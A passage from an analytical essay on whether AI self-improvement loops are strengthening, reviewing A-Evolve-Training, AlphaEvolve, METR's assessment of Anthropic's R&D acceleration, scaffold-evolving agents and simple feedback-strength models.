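4. A meta agent reads that report and rewrites the instructions for the next round, including which settings to adopt and which ideas to drop.

| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
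|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Shi and colleagues consider what happened after the second round more important than the final score. The model did worst on equation puzzles, where its internal score had been stuck at about 0.65. The agents focused on these puzzles and raised the score to as much as 0.82. This brought the internal average to a record, but the leaderboard score barely changed. When the system gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the internal equation score fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta agent then told the next round's agents to look for changes that might raise the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one.

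The paper seems to overstate this by presenting it as a discovery, on the grounds that the system "changed what counted as evidence" and did not merely optimise. People had already chosen which score to trust when they wrote the meta agent's fixed rules, which made the leaderboard the authority and required the agent to watch the gap between the two scores. The collecting agent's report also had a standing section for comparing them. The system did apply a general warning about misleading metrics to a case that nobody had pointed out to it, which is useful behaviour in an unattended system.

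The leaderboard result also needs some caution. Shi and colleagues call the score "held-out", but the system checked the leaderboard after each round and used it to guide its work. The last two gains were 0.01 each, and the researchers ran the campaign only once. By the second round, chance variation between training runs was large enough to make small gains on the internal test unreliable.

The 30-billion-parameter model did not improve itself, because it never trained anything. Coding agents did the training, running on a model that the paper doesn't name, and they started every round from the original setup rather than from the previous winner. Each round passed on a written search policy, with the best settings so far and a list of approaches that had failed. In Yudkowsky's terms this is non-recursive optimisation. It would become recursive if the researchers put the trained model in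 charge of the next campaign and it ran the campaign better. Practice at bit puzzles probably didn't prepare it to do that.

The experiment bears on one obstacle to the early-loop view, that trials become very expensive once an agent edits training code. Shi and colleagues estimate, as a rough illustration, that one trial at this scale costs about a thousand times as much as one with a 124-million-parameter model, where a training run can take five minutes. Their system still made progress with only 32 agent sessions. They also ran it on Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but without human entries for comparison, so those runs show only that the system can finish the job at that size.

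Shi and colleagues argue that a research system must eventually be able to post-train a frontier-class model from start to finish to deserve the label "recursive self-improvement". They say their result meets this requirement once, narrowly, and is not evidence that recursive self-improvement is close to solved. The requirement is weaker than the inheritance criterion in one respect, because a system can meet it even if the model it trains never takes part in later training.

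### AlphaEvolve and the models behind it

AlphaEvolve, from 2025, comes closer to a closed loop because Google used its output in producing the Gemini models, the same models that propose AlphaEvolve's changes. Google DeepMind reported in its white paper that AlphaEvolve simplified a chip circuit and found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which take up much of the work in training a model. The new method made one important routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

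So Gemini did help make later Gemini models, but only slightly. A 1% saving makes training cheaper without making the model more capable. Google could use the saving for a slightly longer training run, but 1% more computation would hardly improve the next model or its ability to find further savings. A series of such savings could still be worth a great deal of money, but it would be recursive improvement with an effect on capability too small to notice.

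Open versions of AlphaEvolve, such as OpenEvolve, have since made the method available outside Google, as Shi and colleagues note. Their own system, A-Evolve-Training, applies the same basic idea to a larger target. AlphaEvolve evolves an algorithm that an evaluator can score directly, whereas A-Evolve-Training evolves the code and data that produce a model, so testing a change requires training the model. The wider field has also grown quickly. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, 76% of the papers on automated AI research appeared in 2026.

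### Anthropic's figures and METR's assessment

The most detailed figures for a whole laboratory come from Anthropic. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. They don't measure how quickly results arrive, since a laboratory could hand a quarter of its research to AI and get no faster if the AI took as long as the people it replaced.

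Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up in progress rose through the autumn. Its August risk report said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In September the company still found no sustained doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the technical document released with Claude Opus 5.5 that month gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that a later one for a Haiku model gave about 1.7 times.

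METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave a higher figure. It concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR used Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including training data, compute use and results for unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

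The published part of the argument relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The data included three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. Outsiders who know only the public models see less of the acceleration.

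METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Rodriguez says part of the reasoning is that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, because the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help.

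Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part. One researcher attributed promising new directions to people being able to "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. The two estimates are compatible in principle. If 45% of the time in a research project went on things staff can't speed up, such as waiting for training runs, a twelvefold gain in everything else would roughly double the overall pace.

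### How far to trust the doubling

Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, as METR acknowledges. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defence of the redactions by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that revealing what drives the acceleration would give away commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. Helping other companies go faster is a serious concern if the acceleration is real, but it also means that the public is likely to see less of the evidence for acceleration as that evidence gets stronger.

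Salvaggio describes the assessment as "commissioned" by Anthropic, which could suggest payment. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic invited METR, which is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its work. AI companies have given METR access to their models and free usage. The redactions give more reason to doubt the assessment than money does.

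The visible evidence is also consistent with a much smaller effect. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or because its models were less tuned to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, some of its progress would have come from reaching a level others had already reached, which is usually easier than getting there first.

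The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different route that Rodriguez describes. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs tend to produce a one-off jump in ability. Fitting a line through such a jump makes it look like a lasting change of pace. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic left unredacted. He may well be right, but outsiders can't check this against the evidence.

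If the rate was 1.9 and the AI share was 80%, AI added between eight and nine months of progress, measured at the old pace, to one year of work. If the rate was 1.4 with the same share, AI added less than four months.

Both estimates concern tasks whose answers are easy to check. Salvaggio points out that developers now train models directly on such tasks, rewarding them when an automatic check confirms the answer. This raises scores in mathematics and programming, but he doubts that it equally improves the other abilities that AI research needs. METR lists the same limitation and adds that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. METR also gives reasons why its figure may be too low, including that further automation could speed up progress again.

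Anthropic's position has since moved closer to METR's. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic says in the latest filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed its threshold of two years of progress in one year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

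### Who chooses the research

A laboratory can double its pace while people still decide what it studies. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They wrote in October, before METR published, but nothing in METR's public findings contradicts them. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

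Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by the laboratories on how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements began as an AI's idea. The last figure would be especially useful because it would show how far progress still depends on people's ideas.

A July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Salvaggio discusses, offers some direct evidence that choosing is the harder part. The study gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. The agents did not use feedback well or start again when an approach had clearly failed. The study covers only two cases, and Anthropic's most capable internal models are newer than the ones it tested. Still, the results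 fit what Anthropic's employees told METR, which is that AI mostly speeds up research that people direct.

Chen and colleagues divide the difficulty into checking whether a result is good and deciding which questions deserve an evaluation. Checking gets easier as researchers build better automatic evaluators, but these don't help with choosing the questions.

### From a scaffold loop to a laboratory loop

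The early-loop view depends on extending findings about scaffolds to whole laboratories, because nobody expects better file editors alone to cause an intelligence explosion. The best argument for extending them is that the work is similar. Much of the help Claude gives Anthropic's researchers consists of writing code and running experiments, which a self-rewriting agent also does. Trying ten ideas to see which one works is a small version of the search the Darwin Gödel Machine carries out. A better scaffold can also contribute directly to the larger loop, because a laboratory could put an improved research agent, such as the one AIDE² produced, to work the same day without training a new model.

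But a large gain in one part of a system can be a small gain in the whole. In the AlphaEvolve example, a routine became 23% faster and training took 1% less time. Suppose, more generously, that evolved scaffolds let AI work 50% faster and that AI does half the work in a research project. The time needed falls to

0.5 + 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.83

of what it was, so the laboratory works about 20% faster. For the effect to grow, the models that arrive sooner would also have to produce better scaffolds than their predecessors did, and by a large enough margin to survive the same dilution again.

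A stalled scaffold loop is also weak evidence that a laboratory would stall, because the loop may have got all it can out of one frozen model, whereas a laboratory can train a new one. Similarly, a doubling of Anthropic's pace would not show that its agents' scaffolds improve themselves, because better weights could have produced the whole increase.

Methods don't carry over reliably either. Inheriting code from earlier agents was essential for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but a similar approach failed for Shi and colleagues. They first built a team of specialised agents that worked from one another's intermediate results, as human researchers do. Unnoticed variations accumulated along with the intended changes until the researchers could no longer tell which changes had helped. Repeating each run can average out this noise with small models, but it is impractical when a single run takes weeks.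 They therefore started every round from the same code and passed on only written lessons. If a design rule already reverses between scaffolds and one stage of training a mid-sized model, there is little reason to expect the growth of a scaffold loop to predict the growth of a laboratory.

The units probably differ most in how they find out whether they have improved. A self-rewriting agent gets a benchmark score within hours. A laboratory has benchmarks too, but it must also decide which abilities to measure and when a measure has stopped being useful. In A-Evolve-Training, an outside leaderboard showed that the internal test was misleading, but no leaderboard can show whether a research programme was worth starting. Salvaggio argues that something has to generate the signal that guides improvement and change it when necessary, and that current models can't do this equally well at every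 level of their own design. He adds that the agents in a swarm are usually copies of one model with the same training, so they tend to converge on the same approaches. People in a laboratory supply some of the missing variety.

Anyone arguing that recursive self-improvement has begun would find better evidence in METR's assessment than in any experiment with self-rewriting agents, because the assessment concerns the unit that could produce an intelligence explosion. But it supports a different claim, because the "self" it describes includes Anthropic's researchers. A doubling that depends on their choices is not evidence that the models could keep up the pace without them.

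## Whether the loop gets stronger with better base models

Developers keep releasing better base models, and proponents of the early-loop view expect self-rewriting agents to benefit. That expectation can mean any of three things:

1. **Higher scores.** A better model solves more tasks in any given scaffold.
2. **Larger scaffold gains.** An evolved scaffold adds more points to a better model than to a worse one.
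3. **Better edits.** A better model improves an agent more, given the same starting agent, the same number of attempts and the same model solving the tasks.

Nobody disputes that better base models raise scores, and they would do so even if no agent ever edited itself. Larger gains from the scaffold would make the result of a finished search more valuable, but a scaffold written by a person could also produce larger gains with a better model. The loop itself would get stronger only if better models made better edits. Even then, the improvement would come from outside the loop, because a loop around a frozen model uses better models without producing them.

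### Moving an evolved scaffold to another model

Researchers can test whether better models gain more from a scaffold by swapping the model inside a finished one. Zhang and colleagues did this with the first and best agents from their Darwin Gödel Machine runs. Liu and colleagues did it with the Mendel Gödel Machine, which had evolved its scaffold with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from April 2026. An asterisk marks the model that solved the tasks during the search.

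| Experiment | Solving model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, SWE-bench (200 tasks) | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)* | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| Darwin, Polyglot (225 tasks) | o3-mini* | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
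| Mendel, SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* | 68.3% | 78.3% | 10.0 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% | 30.0 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench results are the best evidence that better base models gain more from a scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 10.5 points more than its predecessor from a scaffold that had evolved without it. One possible reason is that some of the evolved features, such as writing several solutions and picking one, help only if the model often writes a good solution and can identify it. But if we treat the four scores as independent samples, the 10.5-point difference has a standard error of about six points, so it could be partly luck.

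The smaller gain with o3-mini is harder to interpret. That model came out after Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and scored slightly higher with the starting scaffold, so it wasn't clearly the weaker model. The scaffold had evolved with Claude, so it may have suited another Claude model better than one from a different company.

The pattern reverses on Polyglot, where the evolved scaffold added 16.5 points to o3-mini and almost nothing to either Claude model. A gain of 1.3 points on 225 tasks is three more tasks solved, which is weak support for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the improvements generalise across models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) in the crude starting scaffold also beat o3-mini in the evolved one, so switching models raised the score more than the entire search did.

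In the Mendel results, the gain was largest where the starting score was lowest. This is weak evidence about how model strength affects the gain, because Liu and colleagues ran the DeepSeek models with reasoning mode off and Qwen with it on. The larger DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also started with a lower score than the smaller one. Both groups found that an evolved scaffold can help a model that wasn't used to evolve it, but their results don't support a general rule that better models benefit more.

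The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) also concludes that larger solving models don't consistently benefit more. It adds that runtime checks, memory stores and modular control loops carry over between models far better than prompt wording does.

None of the swap tests bears on better edits, because the scaffold was finished before the new model arrived.

### STOP with GPT-4 and weaker models

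The earliest evidence on editing comes from STOP, the 2023 system that repeatedly rewrote a short improver program. Zelikman and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. The practice task was learning parity with noise. A program receives ten-bit strings, each with a label indicating whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to label new strings correctly.

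With the original improver, GPT-3.5's solutions averaged 65% accuracy, compared with 61% for GPT-4, whose more elaborate programs often ran out of time. GPT-4's average score across five runs then rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement, but GPT-3.5's average across 25 runs fell, and only three of those runs gained 3% or more.

GPT-3.5 proposed reasonable strategies, including genetic algorithms and local search, but often implemented them too simply or incorrectly. One strategy replaced random strings in a few lines of code, which did little harm to a short puzzle solution but damaged the longer improver program. In other runs, most of its changes made things worse, so the selection step favoured improvers that just returned the original program, and progress stopped. Mixtral declined more slowly, partly because most of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation.

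The comparison supports the claim about better edits fairly well, even though each model both rewrote the improver and solved the puzzles. GPT-3.5 solved the puzzles slightly better at the start, so weak puzzle-solving can't explain why its results got worse as the loop ran. This is evidence of a threshold that a model must pass before the loop works, but it doesn't show that gains keep growing as models improve beyond it.

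Newer models have passed that threshold. In 2023, Zelikman and colleagues thought STOP was unlikely to work consistently with any open model then available. By 2026, Liu and colleagues got large gains from an open model with 35 billion parameters. *Self-Harness* (2026), which lets a fixed model propose limited edits to its own scaffold, reports improvement in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

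### Running the same loop with different models

The Mendel Gödel Machine gained 42 points on 60 Polyglot tasks with 24 edits and 200 attempts at single tasks, while the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 points with 80 edits. We would expect this if better models waste fewer edits, but the two experiments also used different starting agents and outer loops. The outer loop matters a lot. The older Huxley-Gödel method gained only 27 points when it started from the same Qwen agent as the Mendel Gödel Machine and had the same budget. On SWE-bench, the Mendel Gödel Machine rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, while the Huxley-Gödel method rose to 73.3%.

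Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by repeating the SWE-bench experiment with the same method but a different model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model specialised for programming. Its score rose from 33.3% to 41.7%. They conclude that a bigger coding model isn't necessarily better at improving itself. They suggest that the hard part of an edit is diagnosing why the agent failed, which takes general reasoning. The smaller Qwen model does better on reasoning tests, scoring 86.0% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 74.5% for the coding model.

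The explanation is plausible, but the experiment hardly tests it. On 60 tasks, the coding model went from 20 solved to 25, and the smaller model went from 41 to 47. The gains differ by only one task, and most of the gap between the final scores existed at the start. The smaller model removed a larger share of its failures (6 of 19, compared with 5 of 40), but the coding model gained more relative to its starting score, so a comparison between loops needs to fix its measure in advance. The text of the appendix that discusses the result also gives the smaller model's final score as 61.7%, but the paper's tables give 78.3%.

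Darzi and colleagues provide stronger evidence, with twelve runs per condition and test tasks not used in the search. They ran the same scaffold-editing loop with a 2024 version of GPT-4o and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about a year later. In each case, the same model proposed the edits and solved the tasks. They also compared Huxley-Gödel selection with their own method, which predicts which edits will help before running them.

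| Benchmark | Model | Starting scaffold | Their method | Huxley-Gödel selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | GPT-4o | 81.2% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3% | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| Polyglot | GPT-4o | 22.0% | 28.4% | 25.7% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.4% | 65.2% | 64.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 started 35 points ahead of GPT-4o on Polyglot. Darzi and colleagues' method then added 7.8 points to Claude's score and 6.4 to GPT-4o's, while Huxley-Gödel selection added 6.6 and 3.7. The differences between the two models' gains are small compared with the variation between runs. On HumanEval+, GPT-4o gained more than Claude with one method and slightly less with the other. A much better model therefore didn't produce a much larger gain in this loop. One argument that better models do strengthen the loop is that Claude's remaining Polyglot tasks were probably harder, and it still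 eliminated 18% of its failures with Darzi and colleagues' method, compared with 8% for GPT-4o.

### The argument that better models absorb the scaffold

The gains may shrink as base models improve, because a scaffold often supplies something the model lacks, such as a reminder to run the tests or a check that the agent has changed the right file. Developers train newer models on long programming tasks, so the models increasingly do these things without a reminder. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved a check for empty changes, which would not help a model that never submits one. If each generation of models does more of what scaffolds used to do, there will be fewer improvements left for the loop to make, however well the model edits.

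Scores on SWE-bench Verified fit this account. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects results for the same models in different scaffolds:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 |

Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, scored 76.8% with the Opus models, less than a percentage point below the best score. The comparison is rough because the results come from different sources, the set of scaffolds varies by model, and the last row combines two models.

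Better-controlled studies also found little benefit from elaborate scaffolds. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models work through sequences of requests on the same codebases, and compared three fuller scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent for each model. The fuller scaffold did clearly worse in five of the twelve comparisons and clearly better in none. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three recent models in several scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. If agents solve about half the tasks, those shares correspond to typical differences in success rate of roughly eight percentage points between models and three between scaffolds. The scaffold affected token use more, at least for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

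The most recent example involves GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports that Astra scored between 92.6% and 97.6% with scaffolds it built itself, and 99.9% with a simple scaffold that preserves the model's reasoning from step to step. The self-built scaffolds therefore added nothing over a good simple one, but the choice of simple scaffold mattered a great deal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored only 62.7% in its standard scaffold. The scaffold behind the 99.9% score uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, so some of the scaffold's work moved into the developer's software rather than into the model's weights.

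Other results also count against simple absorption. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified in which a general-purpose scaffold replaced one made for programming. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68% to 34%, and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. These drops show that a recent model still needs suitable tools. The loop depends on further gains from a search that already starts with suitable tools, and these results don't show that such a search would find another 34 points.

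*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested the absorption argument on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, after predicting that the best models would depend less on their scaffolds than mid-tier models. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports that on the harder questions, the most capable model instead gained the most from its scaffold. It also describes a 2026 comparison of ten models in two scaffolds, in which better models gained less from the fuller scaffold when repairing reported bugs but more on open-ended work across a codebase.

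This suggests that models stop benefiting from help on tasks they have mastered but still benefit from it on harder ones. If so, a loop trained on short bug repairs should yield smaller improvements with each generation of models. A loop trained on longer, less defined work might keep producing useful changes, if that work can be scored reliably.

### The decline of SWE-bench

Much of the evidence for absorption comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that researchers no longer trust. By 2026, Liu and colleagues' agent, before making any edits, scored higher on part of the benchmark than the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved agent had in 2025. The best public scaffolds were by then scoring close to 80% with the strongest models.

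Some of that rise may come from memory, since models may have seen the published solutions during training. Zhang and colleagues considered this likely in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and the news site The Decoder describe a February 2026 audit of the benchmark in which OpenAI confirmed that frontier models had seen some of the problems. The audit also examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

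Both defects could make scaffolds look less useful than they are. A scaffold adds little when the model has already memorized the solution. And 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, so an agent that solved every problem correctly might still score only about 84%. Scores in the high seventies are close to that limit, which may partly explain the small range between scaffolds for the Opus models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* is an attempt at a cleaner replacement, which makes its finding that scaffolds matter little for success more convincing. But it compares scaffolds that people designed and doesn't test how much searching for better ones could add.

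### Separating the editing model from the solving model

When the same model edits the scaffold and solves the tasks, better editing and absorption can cancel out. Suppose the best scaffold within reach would add h points to the solving model's score, and the editing model finds a fraction f of those points within a fixed budget. The loop then gains f × h points. As models improve, better editing raises f and absorption lowers h.

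Researchers could separate the two with four experiments, pairing an old and a new editing model with an old and a new solving model. The numbers here are invented:

| | Old solving model (h = 40) | New solving model (h = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Old editing model (f = 0.3) | 12 points | 6 points |
| New editing model (f = 0.6) | 24 points | 12 points |

The new model is twice as good an editor, but someone who only ran each model with itself would see a gain of 12 points both times and miss the improvement. Darzi and colleagues found similar gains for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may or may not differ in this way. The opposite mistake is also possible, because the gains would rise without any improvement in editing if h grew and f stayed the same.

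The four experiments would each need several runs, and all would have to start from the same scaffold, allow the same number of edits and tokens, and test the result on tasks not used in the search. The gains might not multiply as neatly as in the table, since a new editing model could write scaffolds that work better for itself than for the old solving model. Comparing the two rows within each column would still show whether the new model makes better edits for that solver.

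Nobody appears to have published all four combinations for a self-rewriting agent. Several studies have pieces of the design:

- The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run used Claude to edit and o3-mini to solve, but Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the pairing.
- *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) treats the model that proposes edits and the model that solves tasks as separate choices, but uses the same frozen model for both.
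- *Harness-R1* (2026) trained a model specifically to edit scaffolds, and it did better than prompting a larger model to do the job. After the solving model had received further training, a retrained editor could still improve its scaffold.

The *Harness-R1* result is probably the closest to a test of better edits. It shows that the choice of editing model matters and that a stronger solver can still benefit. But special training in editing may matter more than general ability, so we can't infer from this result how much the next general-purpose model would add. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* also says that small task models still need a stronger outside model to edit their scaffolds, whereas capable coding models can edit their own. That implies that a better editor helps a weak solver, the comparison in the left-hand column of the table. It doesn't show whether a better editor still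 helps when the models are already good programmers.

The experiment should also record how often an edit leaves the agent working. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reanalysed the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs and found no sign that better agents made edits that raised scores more, but better agents did break the code less often. When agents edited themselves on SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the first agent made every edit. Between the first and second halves of the run, the rate rose from 43% to 55% when agents edited themselves and fell from 42% to 23% when the first agent made every edit.

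A newer model might rarely break the code in either condition. It would then get more useful trials from the same budget, which would make it a better editor. But self-editing would also lose much of the advantage it had over a fixed editor in the original experiment. Better models could therefore speed up the search while making self-editing less important. Researchers could check this by adding a fixed-editor control to each of the four combinations.

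Cost is one obstacle, since five runs of each combination would come to about $440,000 at the price of the original SWE-bench experiment, not counting controls. Polyglot is far cheaper, but the Mendel Gödel Machine's scaffold already solves 96.9% of it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which leaves very little room to measure what a better editing model could add.

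## When a feedback loop accelerates and when it levels off

Better base models could strengthen a self-improvement loop without causing runaway growth. Each improvement may help an agent find the next one, but the run can still level off if the resulting gains keep shrinking. The outcome depends on the loop's feedback strength, which is how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces.

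### A model with one number

Call the feedback strength k and suppose that it stays constant. An improvement of 1 makes the agent a better editor, which leads to a further improvement of k. That one leads to another of k × k, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k).

With k = 0.7, the gains are 1, 0.7, 0.49, 0.34 and so on, and their total approaches about 3.3. With k above 1, each gain is larger than the last, and the total grows until something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, stops it.

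| k | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | No limit |

The last two rows end up very far apart, but they differ by only two units after five rounds, so they would be hard to distinguish in a short, noisy run.

A loop with k below 1 can still speed up progress a great deal, because it multiplies improvements that come from elsewhere. Suppose developers add one unit of improvement every round by other means. With k = 0.7, each of those units eventually grows to 3.3 units, so progress settles at 3.3 times its pace without the loop. Doubling the pace requires a k of only 0.5. METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that would die out if people stopped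 contributing.

### Why a score curve can't reveal k

Suppose an agent starts at 20% on a benchmark and rises in successive rounds to 30%, 37%, 41.9% and 45.3%. Each gain is 0.7 times the last, so the score may level off at about 53.3%, but it doesn't follow that k is 0.7.

A process with no feedback could produce the same numbers. Suppose the crude starting scaffold leaves room for 33.3 points of improvement, and an editor that never gets better finds 30% of what remains in each round. It finds 10 points, then 7, then 4.9. Here k is zero, and the gains shrink only because each round leaves less to find.

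These scores could also come from steady improvement on a capped test. If faulty tests make 46.7% of the tasks impossible to pass, the score can't exceed 53.3%. An agent's skill could rise by the same amount every round, each time removing 30% of its remaining failures on the other tasks, and its score would still level off along exactly this curve.

A frozen base model could have the same effect on a test without faulty tasks. The editor might improve every round while the remaining edits got harder, because the scaffold was approaching the best that the model could use. If these two effects balanced, each round would still close 30% of the remaining gap. Scores would then start rising again with a new model, which wouldn't happen if faulty tasks set the limit.

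Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings. A program that gains 100 Elo points a year improves at a constant rate in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 every year. The same history can therefore look steady or exponential, and "one unit of improvement" is undefined without a choice of scale.

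One way around the problem of easy gains is to measure how much work or money the next improvement takes from a fixed starting point. Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, in response to the common observation that agents contribute to research but pick only low-hanging fruit. METR has applied this kind of measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and each 1% gain took very roughly 16 hours of human work. Agents had made only small contributions to the contest when METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version to work on, with a budget of up to $10,000. This starting point makes it much harder for agents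 to do well through easy fixes, but the test measures their skill at one moment, not whether that skill feeds back into further improvement.

### The reproduction number

Mikhail Burtsev's model of a research organisation, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, centres on a quantity like the one epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. An outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average. Burtsev's reproduction number is

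R = χa / σ,

where

- a is the recursive gain, the proportional rise in later research productivity that a small increase in AI's research capability would cause if nothing got in the way
- χ (chi) is the operational closure, the share of that rise that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next system
- σ (sigma) is the hardening rate, the proportional fall in research productivity that the same increase causes because the remaining problems are harder

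Suppose a small step forward would raise research productivity by 6%, half of that gain survives, and the step makes further progress 4% harder. Then R is 0.5 × 6 / 4 = 0.75, and the effect of an extra improvement fades over successive cycles. If the laboratory got faster at checking and adopting AI's contributions, so that 80% of the gain survived, R would rise to 1.2 and the effect would grow, even though the AI itself would be no more capable than before.

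Progress continues even when R is below 1, because people and hardware keep raising capability. R describes only what happens to an additional gain on top of that. In the simplest version of the model, more researchers or more chips speed up progress without changing R, because the field also reaches the harder problems sooner. Fast progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for R to exceed 1, and a loop whose R has just passed 1 may look like ordinary acceleration for some time.

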